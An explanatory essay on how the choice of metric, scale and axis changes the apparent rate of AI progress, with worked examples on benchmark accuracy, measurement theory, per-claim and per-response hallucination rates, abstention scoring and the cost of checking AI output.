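# How the choice of metric changes the apparent rate of AI progress

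## What a rate of improvement means

The rate of AI progress is the speed at which artificial intelligence systems become better at the things people want from them. Researchers cannot measure it directly, so they give successive systems the same test, or record how people use them, and plot the results as numbers against time. The slope of the line represents the rate. People disagree widely about what such plots show, with some seeing exponential growth and others a curve that is flattening out. They disagree partly over facts about the systems, and partly because the same results can produce a flattening line or a steepening one, depending on which number the researcher plots.

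The choice matters in practice because Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a safety threshold that refers to AI capabilities advancing at double the rate it would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to AI research. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which compares such rules at three leading developers, tries to turn that wording into a test outsiders could run. It fits a trend line to each company's scores on a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule) and uses that line as the baseline. The paper describes benchmark scores as imperfect measures of capability but uses them for lack of another objective option.

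A metric is a rule that turns what an AI system does into a number. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017), a project of the digital-rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, distinguishes problems, metrics and measurements. Recognising what a photograph shows is a problem. The share of pictures in a particular collection that a program labels wrongly is a metric for that problem, which usually has several. The score of one program on one date is a measurement. People who argue about the pace of AI often draw conclusions about the problem from the measurement without considering the metric.

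Three shapes of growth come up throughout the subject. A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount in every period, as in 10, 20, 30, 40. It grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every period, as in 10, 20, 40, 80, so its doubling time is constant. It levels off when its gains shrink towards zero, as in 50, 75, 87.5, 93.75. Exponential growth can be slow. Savings at 1% annual interest grow exponentially and take about 70 years to double. A bounded metric, which has a highest possible value, must eventually level off if the systems keep improving, however good they become.

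### Five models and one set of results

Suppose a developer releases one AI model a year and tests each on the same large set of tasks. The first model fails 20% of the tasks, and each later model fails half as many as the one before. Everything in the table follows from these invented figures.

| Model | Error rate | Accuracy | Gain in accuracy | Relative error reduction | Odds of success | Log-odds | Tasks per failure |
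|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 80% | – | – | 4 | 1.39 | 5 |
| B | 10% | 90% | 10 points | 50% | 9 | 2.20 | 10 |
| C | 5% | 95% | 5 points | 50% | 19 | 2.94 | 20 |
| D | 2.5% | 97.5% | 2.5 points | 50% | 39 | 3.66 | 40 |
| E | 1.25% | 98.75% | 1.25 points | 50% | 79 | 4.37 | 80 |

Model B's row shows how each column is calculated. The model fails on 10 tasks in 100, so its accuracy, the share of tasks it gets right, is 90%, ten points above model A's. Its error rate is 10%, half of model A's 20%, so the relative error reduction is 50%. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, here 90 divided by 10, or 9. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. On average, the model attempts ten tasks for each failure, including the failed task.

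On a plot of accuracy, progress slows, with each year's gain half the size of the last. Relative error reduction stays at 50% every year. Log-odds rise by 0.81, 0.75, 0.72 and 0.71, which on a chart is a nearly straight line that flattens slightly. Tasks per failure grow exponentially, doubling every year. The log-odds line is nearly straight because the odds equal tasks per failure minus one. Once failures are rare, halving the error rate therefore almost exactly doubles the odds, and doubling any number adds 0.69 to its natural logarithm.

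These results are consistent with each other. Anyone who knows a model's accuracy can calculate its odds, log-odds and tasks per failure, and vice versa. Two forecasters could therefore look at the same five test runs and report different trends, one saying that progress is levelling off and the other that it is exponential.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this point with two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the code at regular intervals and wants it to be right each time. Her metric cannot exceed 100%, and as models approach that figure she sees less and less difference between them. The other wants the longest piece of work that the AI can finish within some tolerance for error, and his metric has no upper limit. In chess, the share of games that a program wins against people also cannot exceed 100%, and any cheap smartphone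 can now beat a world champion, so progress on that metric ended long ago. But programs are still getting stronger against one another. A Bradley-Terry rating, in which a player with twice the strength of an opponent has two-to-one odds of winning, can keep rising as long as the better program keeps finding ways to win.

The choice of metric also affects whether a lagging developer appears to be catching up. Suppose each new model fails half as often as the last, and a second developer stays exactly one model behind the first. Its deficit in accuracy shrinks from 10 percentage points to 5, then 2.5, then 1.25, while its deficit in tasks per failure grows from 5 to 10, then 20, then 40. Fogelson and colleagues prove more generally that if two developers' computing power grows exponentially at different rates, and more computing power never makes a model worse, their scores on any bounded metric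 eventually converge. On many unbounded metrics, the gap persists. Restricting a rival's access to chips would therefore only delay the rival if a bounded metric captures what matters, but could preserve a lasting lead if an unbounded one does.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

An older body of theory explains which statements about such numbers depend on the choice of metric. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether human sensation can be measured, but after seven years its members still disagreed. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the Harvard psychologist Stevens argued that their dispute was really about the meaning of "measurement", which he defined as the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules. Different rules produce different kinds of scale, which we can tell apart by asking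 how far we could change the numbers and still have the scale serve its purpose.

On an ordinal scale only the order counts. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness runs from 1 to 10 and rests on which mineral scratches which. Replacing the ten numbers by their squares would lose nothing, since the harder mineral would still have the higher number. On an interval scale equal differences mean equal amounts, and the permissible changes are multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant. Celsius and Fahrenheit are the usual examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out that an object at 60°C is not twice as hot as one at 30°C, and conversion shows why: in Fahrenheit the two readings are 140 and 86, and the apparent doubling has vanished. A ratio scale has a true zero, as length, mass and duration do, so the only permissible change is multiplication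 by a constant. Twice as long in inches is twice as long in centimetres. (Stevens also had a nominal scale for numbers that serve merely as names, like those on football shirts.)

*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) sorts AI measurements into ordinal, interval and ratio scales. Leaderboard rank is ordinal. A capability score from item response theory, a statistical method that estimates test-takers' ability and the difficulty of test items together, would be an interval measurement if the theory's assumptions held. Training time, energy use and parameter count are ratio measurements.

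Whether progress sped up or slowed down can depend on how the scores are scaled. Suppose successive models A, B and C have accuracies of 80%, 90% and 95%. The gains are 10 and then 5 points, so progress slowed. If each accuracy *x* is replaced by 100/(100 − *x*), the number of tasks per failure, the scores become 5, 10 and 20. The gains are then 5 and 10, so progress sped up, even though the ranking of the models is the same. Given any three rising scores, an order-preserving rescaling can put the middle score anywhere between the other two, so the order of the models doesn't show whether the second gain was larger than the first. If the only permissible rescaling is *ax* + *b*, with *a* positive, both gains are multiplied by the same *a*, so rescaling doesn't change which is larger.

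Claims of exponential growth, such as "capability doubles every year", need a ratio scale, while "progress is accelerating" needs only an interval scale. Adding 100 to every entry in the last column of the table gives 105, 110, 120, 140 and 180. The gains still double each year, but the quantity no longer does.

The choice of metric can determine whether progress meets a threshold defined as a doubling of its rate. Suppose the developer in the table reaches model C on schedule and then speeds up, so that the error rate halves twice in the next twelve months instead of once, falling from 5% to 1.25%. The logarithm of tasks per failure rises exactly twice as fast as in the year before, which meets the threshold. Log-odds rise 1.9 times as fast, just short of it. Accuracy rises by 3.75 points after rising by 5 the year before, so an observer who watches accuracy reports a slowdown. The encyclopedia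 article *Measurement and Measurement Theory* states the principle that science has little use for observational statements whose truth depends on the choice of scale.

Research in the economics of schooling suggests that plausible rescalings can produce such reversals. Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, used reading scores from two large American surveys of children to examine how the gap between Black and white pupils changed from the start of kindergarten to the end of third grade. Researchers normally treat such scores as interval measurements, but Bond and Lang treated them as ordinal and tried other scales that kept every child in the same order. Plausible rescalings reversed the growth of the gap in one survey and greatly reduced that growth in the other.

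Statisticians have long objected to Stevens's scheme, and some of their objections apply here. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) collect the main ones in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*. Calculations that the scheme forbids, such as averaging ordinal scores, often give useful results, as Stevens admitted. Percentages do not fit his categories, because they are bounded at 0 and 100. Whether a calculation makes sense also depends on the question. Velleman and Wilkinson retell a story by the psychometrician Frederic Lord in which a professor is accused of selling first-year students football shirts with unusually low numbers. A statistician properly tests the accusation by averaging the shirt numbers, even though they are only names.

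A score of 95% accuracy is a firm measurement of performance on a test. Stevens later put counts and probabilities in a class of their own, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "absolute" scales because they have a natural unit and cannot be rescaled. A fall in the annual gain from 10 points to 5 is therefore a fact about the test. The difficulty begins when people use the score to measure something broader, such as mathematical skill or general capability.

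### The argument that capability has no natural unit

Two essays on the Effective Altruism Forum raised this difficulty in 2026. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Lizka, 2026) argues that the slopes, speed-ups and turning points people look for in plots of benchmark scores over time are informative only if the scores have natural units, and that most scores do not. A typical benchmark score is the fraction of a mixed set of tasks completed, so the designers' choice of tasks stretches some parts of the scale and squeezes others.

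Benchmark designers can change the apparent rate of progress by choosing how many tasks to include at each level of difficulty. Suppose tasks come in five levels, and AI models master one more level each year. A benchmark of 100 tasks with 20 at each level yields scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. If the designers instead include 5, 10, 20, 25 and 40 tasks at the successive levels, the same models score 5, 15, 35, 60 and 100, and progress seems to accelerate. Reversing that mix gives scores of 40, 65, 85, 95 and 100, so progress seems to level off, even though all three benchmarks rank the models in the same order.

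*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* uses the example of FrontierMath, a benchmark that had 300 hard mathematics problems in its original three tiers. A jump of 20 percentage points means 60 more solved problems. It might come from a broad advance in mathematical skill or from one trick that solves 60 similar problems, and we can't tell which from the score alone. Even the ranking of models is slightly unreliable, because some models solve fewer of the easier problems than their rivals but more of the hardest. Lizka would still use benchmarks for rough ranking and for recording milestones, but would give up statements such as "more than halfway to superhuman coding".

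*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that any measurement of ability involves two steps, from the score to what the test measures, and from there to what people care about. The order of scores carries through both steps even if the links are loose, so whoever scores higher on a maths test is probably better at maths. The size of the difference carries through only if both links are nearly as tight as laws of nature, as in sprinting, where a person who takes 20 seconds over 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional. But someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test is not 50% better at maths than someone who scores 4. Converting the scores to odds does not help. The two results have odds of 3:2 and 2:3, a ratio of 9:4, but "2.25 times as good at maths" is no more credible than "1.5 times as good", because the odds only describe how people answer test questions, and the second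 step remains.

The value of an improvement in success rate also depends on the task. In Lewis's examples, an autopilot is useless until it is almost perfectly reliable, so nearly all the value lies in the last fraction of a percent, whereas an AI that made scientific breakthroughs in only a few attempts out of a hundred would already be transformative. A single capability scale that covers both kinds of work cannot be spaced to reflect the value of each.

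Some replies accept the argument but question its reach. One reader commented under *General capability* that practically everyone who works on these metrics already agrees, which would make the argument a criticism of how the public uses the charts more than of the people who draw them. Another observed that temperature, the standard example of a proper scale, is partly conventional, and that for some purposes the step from 10 to 100 kelvin might count as equal to the step from 100 to 1,000. Scales can also improve. Hardness is ordinal on the Mohs scale, but later methods, such as Brinell, Vickers and Knoop, put it on ratio scales, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*. Lewis allows that AI metrics might improve as thermometers did. Early mercury and alcohol thermometers disagreed until scientists improved theory and instruments by using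 each to correct the other. He doubts that this will happen soon for AI, because thermometers differed only by small distortions, while AI metrics produce curves of different shapes, and AI has few fixed points comparable to freezing and boiling water.

Human performance could supply some fixed points for measuring AI. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) proposes to anchor AI scales to familiar reference points, and warns that even the large international school tests under-represent the world's population, which can distort any claim of "human-level" ability. A reader of *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* suggested that "better than X percent of people at a task we care about" is the best anyone can reasonably do. An outsider can understand that figure, but the difference in skill between the 50th and 60th percentiles need not equal the difference between the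 89th and 99th.

A more direct response is to measure progress in units that already mean something outside the test, such as hours, dollars or failures per thousand uses, instead of units of capability. Lizka is less worried about such metrics, including the profits an AI earns running a business, the time people save by working with AI, and the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a stated probability. Lewis thinks economic indicators are the least bad summary. The amount customers will pay for an upgrade shows what it is worth to them, though it may not show how much more capable the new model is.

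The reply is a good one, but the choice of metric still matters. Two firms could use the five models in the table and see different patterns of improvement. The first gives each model 1,000 tasks a day and pays $10 to repair each failure. Its daily repair bill falls from $2,000 to $1,000, $500, $250 and $125, so each upgrade saves half as much as the one before. The second has one employee who can repair five failures a day, and it assigns as many tasks as she can cover: 25 a day with model A, then 50, 100, 200 and 400. Dollars and tasks are both good units, and both firms have measured correctly, but the first has diminishing returns and the second has exponential growth from the same models.

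A trend measured in a sound unit is not guaranteed to continue either. The reader who said that metric-makers agree with Lewis also called revenue "a pretty nice number", but added that if its trend continued, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of gross world product in about three years.

### The horizontal axis

The horizontal axis of the chart is also a choice, usually between the date, the amount of computation used to train a model (its compute), and cost.

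The same progress looks much harder to achieve when plotted against training compute. In a simplified derivation, Fogelson and colleagues assume that a model's error rate is proportional to compute raised to a small negative power, −*α*. Halving the error rate then takes 2^(1/*α*) times as much compute, or roughly 90 times as much with a well-known published estimate of *α*. If extra training compute were the only source of improvement, model B would need 90 times the compute of model A, model C 8,100 times, and model E about 66 million times, and model E would complete only 16 times as many tasks per failure as model A. Progress can show such severely diminishing returns to compute and still double every year because developers have increased compute exponentially, while better algorithms and hardware have let them get more from each unit of compute and each dollar. *A Rosetta Stone for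 AI Benchmarks* (2025) translates scores from many benchmarks onto one scale, but progress on that scale can also be plotted against either compute or date. A buyer with a fixed budget may prefer to plot performance against the price of running a task.

The yearly rate of improvement also depends on when companies choose to release their models. The table assumes one model a year. If the gaps between the same five models instead shrank from 12 months to 6, then 3, then 1.5, accuracy would still gain 10 points, then 5, 2.5 and 1.25 from one model to the next, but it would rise at a constant 10 points a year.

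## Counting factual errors

The five invented models in the earlier table each failed a known share of tasks, and it was clear what counted as one task. Factual errors take more care to measure because researchers must first decide what to divide them by. A factual error rate is the number of false claims a system makes, or the number of its answers that contain one, divided by the number of chances it had to make a false claim. Many researchers call these errors hallucinations.

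Suppose people ask a chatbot 100 questions. It declines 20 and answers 80, making ten claims in each answer, or 800 in total. Forty claims are false, spread across 24 answers. The error rate is 5% per claim (40 of 800), 30% per response or per question attempted (24 of 80), and 24% per question asked (24 of 100). A hospital might prefer to weight errors by harm. If two of the false claims are dangerous drug doses worth 100 points each, and the other 38 are harmless slips worth one point each, the total is 238 points, or about 2.4 per question asked. A new version that made half as many harmless slips but the same two dosing errors would cut the claim error rate by almost half but the harm score by only 8%.

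Researchers also have to decide what counts as false. A citation can fail because the source doesn't exist, or because it exists but doesn't support the claim. HalluHard, a benchmark of three-turn conversations, checks for both. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, when Claude Opus 4.5 answered research questions, web search cut the rate of non-existent sources by 82%, from 38.6% to 7%, and the rate of unsupported content by 65%, from 83.9% to 29.5%.

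### From false claims to flawed responses

Two of these rates have a simple mathematical link if errors are independent, meaning that one false claim makes another no more or less likely. Let a response contain *n* claims, each false with probability *e*. Each claim is true with probability 1 − *e*, and all of them are true with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. The probability that the response contains at least one error is therefore 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*. For responses of 20 claims, halving the claim error rate has these effects:

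| Claim error rate | Responses with an error | Relative reduction in flawed responses |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 10% | 98.8% to 87.8% | 11% |
| 10% to 5% | 87.8% to 64.2% | 27% |
| 1% to 0.5% | 18.2% to 9.5% | 48% |
| 0.1% to 0.05% | 2.0% to 1.0% | 50% |

When 10% of claims are false, the average response has two false claims, and removing half of them usually leaves at least one. When only 0.1% are false, a flawed response almost always has exactly one false claim, so removing half the false claims fixes half the flawed responses.

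A steady fall in the claim error rate can therefore look uneven in the share of flawless responses. If the claim error rate falls from 20% to 10%, 5%, 2.5% and 1.25% in successive years, the share of flawless responses goes from 1% to 12%, 36%, 60% and 78%. Anyone plotting flawless responses would see progress speed up and then slow down, although the claim error rate halved every year.

The share of responses that contain an error also depends on their length. If a new model gets 5% of its claims wrong instead of 10%, but makes 40 claims per response instead of 20, then 87% of its responses will contain an error, compared with 88% before, assuming errors are independent. HalluHard reports a similar effect in models that reasoned for longer, which wrote longer answers with more claims and so had more room for error.

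In practice, errors often cluster within responses. A model that confuses two people with the same name may also get every later date and job title wrong. Suppose 1,000 responses make 20 claims each and 5% of the claims are false, for a total of 1,000 false claims. If the errors are independent, about 642 responses contain at least one. If the false claims fill whole responses, only 50 responses contain errors, and if they are spread one per response, all 1,000 do. A claim error rate of 5% is thus compatible with a response error rate anywhere from 5% to 100%. Clustering also changes how fast the response error rate falls as models improve. When false claims fill whole responses, halving the claim error rate halves the response error rate, even when errors are common.

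### How laboratories report their gains

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports the drop in factual errors both per claim and per response. On prompts where users had flagged factual errors, GPT-5.4's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its full responses were 18% less likely to contain any error. The per-claim figure makes the same improvement look nearly twice as large.

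The formula predicts this kind of gap between the two figures when errors are common. If errors are independent and each response contains 20 claims, a fall in the claim error rate from about 7.8% to 5.2% would produce both figures, with the share of responses containing at least one error falling from about 80% to 66%. Those rates would be alarming in ordinary use, but they are plausible on prompts where an earlier model had already made errors. Longer responses from GPT-5.4 could also explain part of the gap.

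Figures for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, show the opposite pattern. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* covers the older models GPT-4o and o3 and two versions of GPT-5, one that answers quickly ("main") and one that reasons first ("thinking"). The last column of this table applies the formula to OpenAI's numbers. For GPT-5 thinking, 7.2 correct claims per response and a claim error rate of 4.5% imply about 7.5 claims in total, so the formula gives 1 − 0.955^7.5, or 29%.

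| Model | Claim error rate | Correct claims per response | Responses with a major error | Responses with any error, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 6.8 | 20.6% | 66% |
| GPT-5 main | 9.6% | 5.9 | 11.6% | 48% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 7.7 | 22.0% | 70% |
| GPT-5 thinking | 4.5% | 7.2 | 4.8% | 29% |

OpenAI's reported rates of responses with errors are far lower than the formula predicts. Clustering of false claims in a few responses can hardly explain the whole gap. GPT-5 thinking made about 0.34 false claims per response on average, so if only 4.8% of responses had contained any, about seven of the seven and a half claims in each of those would have been false. The likelier explanation is that OpenAI counted only responses with a "major" error, and most of the false claims were probably too minor to count.

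The share of responses with a major error also fell by more than the claim error rate. From o3 to GPT-5 thinking, the share fell by 78% and the claim error rate by 65%. From GPT-4o to GPT-5 main, the reductions were 44% and 26%. If errors were independent and responses stayed the same length, the share of flawed responses could not fall by a larger proportion than the claim error rate. But the responses got shorter, and major errors may have fallen faster than minor ones. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-5*, used the response figures and reported reductions of about 45% from GPT-4o and about 80% from o3, with web search on and prompts representative of ChatGPT traffic.

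OpenAI has reported later gains in several ways. VentureBeat's *GPT-5.3 Instant cuts hallucinations by 26.8%* and SiliconANGLE (2026) report the company's figures for two fast models, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* gives the response figures for GPT-5.6, which has a larger version called Sol and a smaller one called Luna.

| Model | Compared with | Prompts | What fell | Reduction |
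|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 main | GPT-4o | Like ChatGPT traffic, with search | Flawed responses | about 45% |
| GPT-5 thinking | o3 | Like ChatGPT traffic, with search | Flawed responses | about 80% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | Earlier model | Medicine, law and finance, with search | Hallucinations | 26.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | Earlier model | Medicine, law and finance, no search | Hallucinations | 19.7% |
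| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2 | Flagged by users | False claims | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2 | Flagged by users | Flawed responses | 18% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | Flagged by users | Inaccuracies | 37.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.5 Instant | Medicine, law and finance | Flawed responses | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 Instant | Medicine, law and finance | Flawed responses | 68% |

The last column can't be read as a trend. Multiplying the reductions together would make sense only if every test used the same prompts, grader and unit. The baseline also changes. OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 Instant because Sol was replacing it in ChatGPT. That comparison measures what subscribers gained, but it overstates how much OpenAI's best technology improved if the company already had a more accurate model that reasoned for longer.

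One model's error rate can vary greatly between tests. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%* reports figures from a later OpenAI system card (the technical and safety document that accompanies a release). In that card, 1.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were false and 7.3% of its responses contained a major error. The claim error rate is a quarter of the one in the August 2025 chart, but the response error rate is 1.5 times as high. GPT-5.2 Thinking's claim error rate on the same later test was 0.8%. On HalluHard, a test of intentionally hard questions about law, medicine, research and programming, it hallucinated in 38.2% of cases even with web search.

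OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports error rates on three sets of prompts, which consist of fact-heavy conversations, conversations that users had flagged for errors, and high-stakes medical, legal and financial questions. A language model with web access grades the answers, and OpenAI calculates both the share of claims that are false and the share of responses with at least one false claim. Error rates fell by roughly 60% on all three sets for Sol. For Luna, they fell by more than 60% on the high-stakes questions but only about 30% on the other two sets, so the high-stakes result alone would suggest that the two models had improved about equally. OpenAI chose the prompts to provoke errors and says the rates do not describe average use.

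Prompts on which users flagged errors can exaggerate progress because they come from the failures of older models. Suppose two equally accurate models each get a different, random 10% of questions wrong. On a test made up only of the first model's errors, the first model fails every question and the second fails about 10%. The second appears to have cut errors by 90%, although it is no more accurate overall. The bias is strongest when the model that produced the flagged errors is also the baseline. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests the model, released in September 2026, on such prompts and measures both whether a response contains any error and whether it repeats the error the user reported. A model could do well on the second measure by replacing an old mistake with a new one, so the first is the better guide to overall factuality. Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol by both measures.

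An imperfect grader can make progress seem to stall. Suppose it catches every false claim but also marks 1% of true claims as false. A model that improves from 2% to 1% false claims would then score about 3% and 2%, a reduction of a third instead of a half. When a later model goes from 0.2% to 0.1%, the measured rate falls only from 1.2% to 1.1%, because most of the claims counted as errors are true claims that the grader marked false.

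### Declining to answer

A model can also lower its error rate by answering fewer questions, which researchers call abstention. Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that ordinary training and testing push models to guess instead. They asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and none gave the right title or year. Their mathematical analysis shows that the standard training objectives would lead to errors even if the training text contained none. Most evaluations then make the problem worse by scoring models "in a way that encourages guessing rather than honesty about uncertainty", as OpenAI put it in a post quoted in Futurism's *Lie With A Smile*.

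The scoring rule determines when a model should guess. Suppose a test awards one point for a right answer, gives none for abstaining, and deducts *k* points for a wrong answer. If a model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is *p* − *k*(1 − *p*), which is better than abstaining when *p* exceeds *k*/(1 + *k*). If *k* is zero, as in a test of plain accuracy, guessing raises the expected score whenever the model has any chance of being right. If *k* is 1, the model should answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong, and if *k* is 9, only when it is more than 90% likely to be right.

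A model's hallucination rate can depend heavily on how often it abstains. On *KGHaluBench* (2026), which builds its questions from a database of linked facts, two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, both gave correct descriptions 38.8% of the time. Llama hallucinated on 30.0% of the questions and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama abstained on 31% and Gemma on fewer than 3%. But a user who gets no answer has to look elsewhere, and GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions. *KGHaluBench* suggests that models should point users towards reliable information when they decline to answer.

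AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, penalises wrong answers. Jackson, Keating, Cameron and colleagues (2025) wrote 6,000 questions on business, law, health, software and other fields, which models must answer without web search. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so *k*, the weight on wrong answers, is 1. On the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, while Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, at 54 against Fable's 46. The other figures here are approximate and calculated from the published scores.

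| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong answers, per question asked | 22% | 5% |
| Wrong answers, per question attempted | 24% | 7% |
| Wrong answers, per question not answered correctly | 69% | 11% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |

Fable gives more right answers, but Gemini gives far fewer wrong ones. Which is better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. If each one cancels out half a right answer, Fable leads by 57 points to 56. If it cancels out a whole one, Gemini leads by 8 points. The order changes when the penalty, *k*, is about 0.54 of a right answer. Fable is therefore the better choice for a quiz player who loses nothing by guessing, and Gemini for a journalist who would have to print a correction.

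Artificial Analysis uses the fourth row of that table as its "hallucination rate". It measures how often a model answers wrongly when it should have admitted ignorance, and it can worsen while other metrics improve. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on AA-Omniscience than Claude Opus 4.8, while its hallucination rate was 14 points higher, at 50%. If Opus 4.8 had answered 50% of the questions correctly, its 36% hallucination rate would mean that it answered 18% of all questions wrongly, for a net score of 32. To reach 39, Opus 5 would then need to answer about 59% correctly and 20% wrongly. Its hallucination rate would be much higher even though it gave only slightly more wrong answers, because the share of questions it failed to answer correctly would have fallen from 50% to about 41%.

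A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' list, 1%. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, so MiniCPM5-1B abstained or gave a partial answer on the other 99%. *When Should LLMs Abstain? (2026)* avoids this problem by judging a low answering rate only alongside the error rate among the answers given. Fable 5.1 attempts about 90% of questions and gets 24% of those wrong, while Gemini attempts about 63% and gets 7% wrong.

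Apparent progress since the test began also depends on the metric. When the test launched in November 2025, leading models scored only slightly above zero, so their right answers barely outnumbered their wrong ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' rankings, 57%, but its net score was 20, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro's 33. Since then, the best accuracy has risen by 11 points and the best net score by 21. Both rose even though the October update lowered most models' scores by removing questions that had become too easy. Net scores can rise faster than accuracy because a model gains one point for each wrong answer it replaces with no answer, and two for each it replaces with a right one.

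### When fewer errors save work

Users care about errors partly because checking takes time. Suppose a lawyer asks an AI model for a memo containing 20 factual claims. Checking a claim takes her 1.5 minutes, and correcting a false one takes another 5, so checking the whole memo takes 30 minutes plus 5 for each false claim. If she checks nothing, she loses the equivalent of 305 minutes, on average, to repairs and embarrassment for each false claim.

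| Claim error rate | Expected cost if she checks everything | Expected cost if she checks nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 minutes | 610 minutes |
| 5% | 35 minutes | 305 minutes |
| 1% | 31 minutes | 61 minutes |
| 0.5% | 30.5 minutes | 30.5 minutes |
| 0.25% | 30.3 minutes | 15.3 minutes |
| 0.125% | 30.1 minutes | 7.6 minutes |

If a lawyer's firm requires her to check every claim, further improvements in models soon save her little time. Halving the claim error rate from 10% to 5% saves her five minutes, but halving it from 0.5% to 0.25% saves only 15 seconds. A lawyer who is allowed to stop checking saves just as little from the earlier improvements, but the last one saves her 15 minutes, halving the time the job takes.

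Checking a claim stops being worthwhile when the error rate falls below the cost of checking divided by the extra cost of missing a false claim, here 1.5/300, or 0.5%. If a missed error does ten times as much extra damage, the threshold is 0.05%. If the claim error rate starts at 10% and halves every year, professions with the first threshold can stop checking after a little over four years, and those with the second after more than seven and a half.

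Users also need evidence that the error rate is low enough in their own work, and a laboratory's average over other people's prompts is a poor substitute. Gathering that evidence is laborious. If the true rate were 0.5%, 600 independent claims would contain no errors about 5% of the time. The lawyer would therefore have to check about 600 claims and find no errors before she could be reasonably confident that the rate was below the 0.5% threshold.

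In some fields, it makes sense to compare a model with human experts, who also make mistakes. *Better Call Sol* quotes an OpenAI result in which physicians found fewer flaws in GPT-5.6's answers to difficult health questions than in answers written by physicians. A patient who would have trusted a doctor's answer without checking it has some reason to trust the model's too, provided that the model's flaws are no more dangerous.

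Some tests now penalize serious errors. Harvey LAB-AA, a benchmark of legal assignments, gives no credit to work with a material factual error, such as an invented citation, however good the rest is. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, passed at more than twice the rate of Claude Fable 5.2. This rule suits a lawyer who would have to withdraw the whole document over one such error, but it gives a document with one invented citation the same score as a document with ten.

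A model can also save its users work by marking the claims it is unsure of, even if it makes just as many errors. Suppose 1% of the claims in the lawyer's memos are false, and the model marks two claims in each memo as doubtful. If the marked claims include 80% of the false ones, she can check those two and trust the other 18, of which about 0.2% are false. The total time she can expect to spend falls from 31 minutes to 16.

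## Benchmark accuracy and its ceiling

Most benchmark questions have one correct answer, so researchers usually report accuracy. On a fixed test, the accuracy of successive models tends to follow an S-curve. It starts flat, near the score expected from random guessing, then climbs steeply and flattens near the maximum score.

Accuracy can follow this curve even when models improve at a constant rate. Suppose each question on a test has four options, and the odds that a model can solve a question double every year. When the model can't solve it, it picks an option at random and is right a quarter of the time. Suppose also that the answer key is wrong on 5% of the questions, where a correct answer gets no credit. A model that can solve none of the questions then scores 25%, and a model that can solve all of them scores 95%.

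| Year | Odds of knowing an answer | Answers known | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1:16 | 5.9% | 29.1% | – |
| 1 | 1:8 | 11.1% | 32.8% | 3.7 points |
| 2 | 1:4 | 20.0% | 39.0% | 6.2 points |
| 3 | 1:2 | 33.3% | 48.3% | 9.3 points |
| 4 | 1:1 | 50.0% | 60.0% | 11.7 points |
| 5 | 2:1 | 66.7% | 71.7% | 11.7 points |
| 6 | 4:1 | 80.0% | 81.0% | 9.3 points |
| 7 | 8:1 | 88.9% | 87.2% | 6.2 points |
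| 8 | 16:1 | 94.1% | 90.9% | 3.7 points |

Judged by the scores, progress appears to be speeding up in year 3 and slowing down in year 7, but the log-odds of knowing an answer rise by 0.69 every year.

On real tests the curve also depends on the mix of easy and hard questions, as Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They trained language models of many sizes at Apple and tested them on twelve benchmarks. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most likely continuation of a passage, accuracy rose at an increasing rate as training compute grew, then at a decreasing rate once compute was high.

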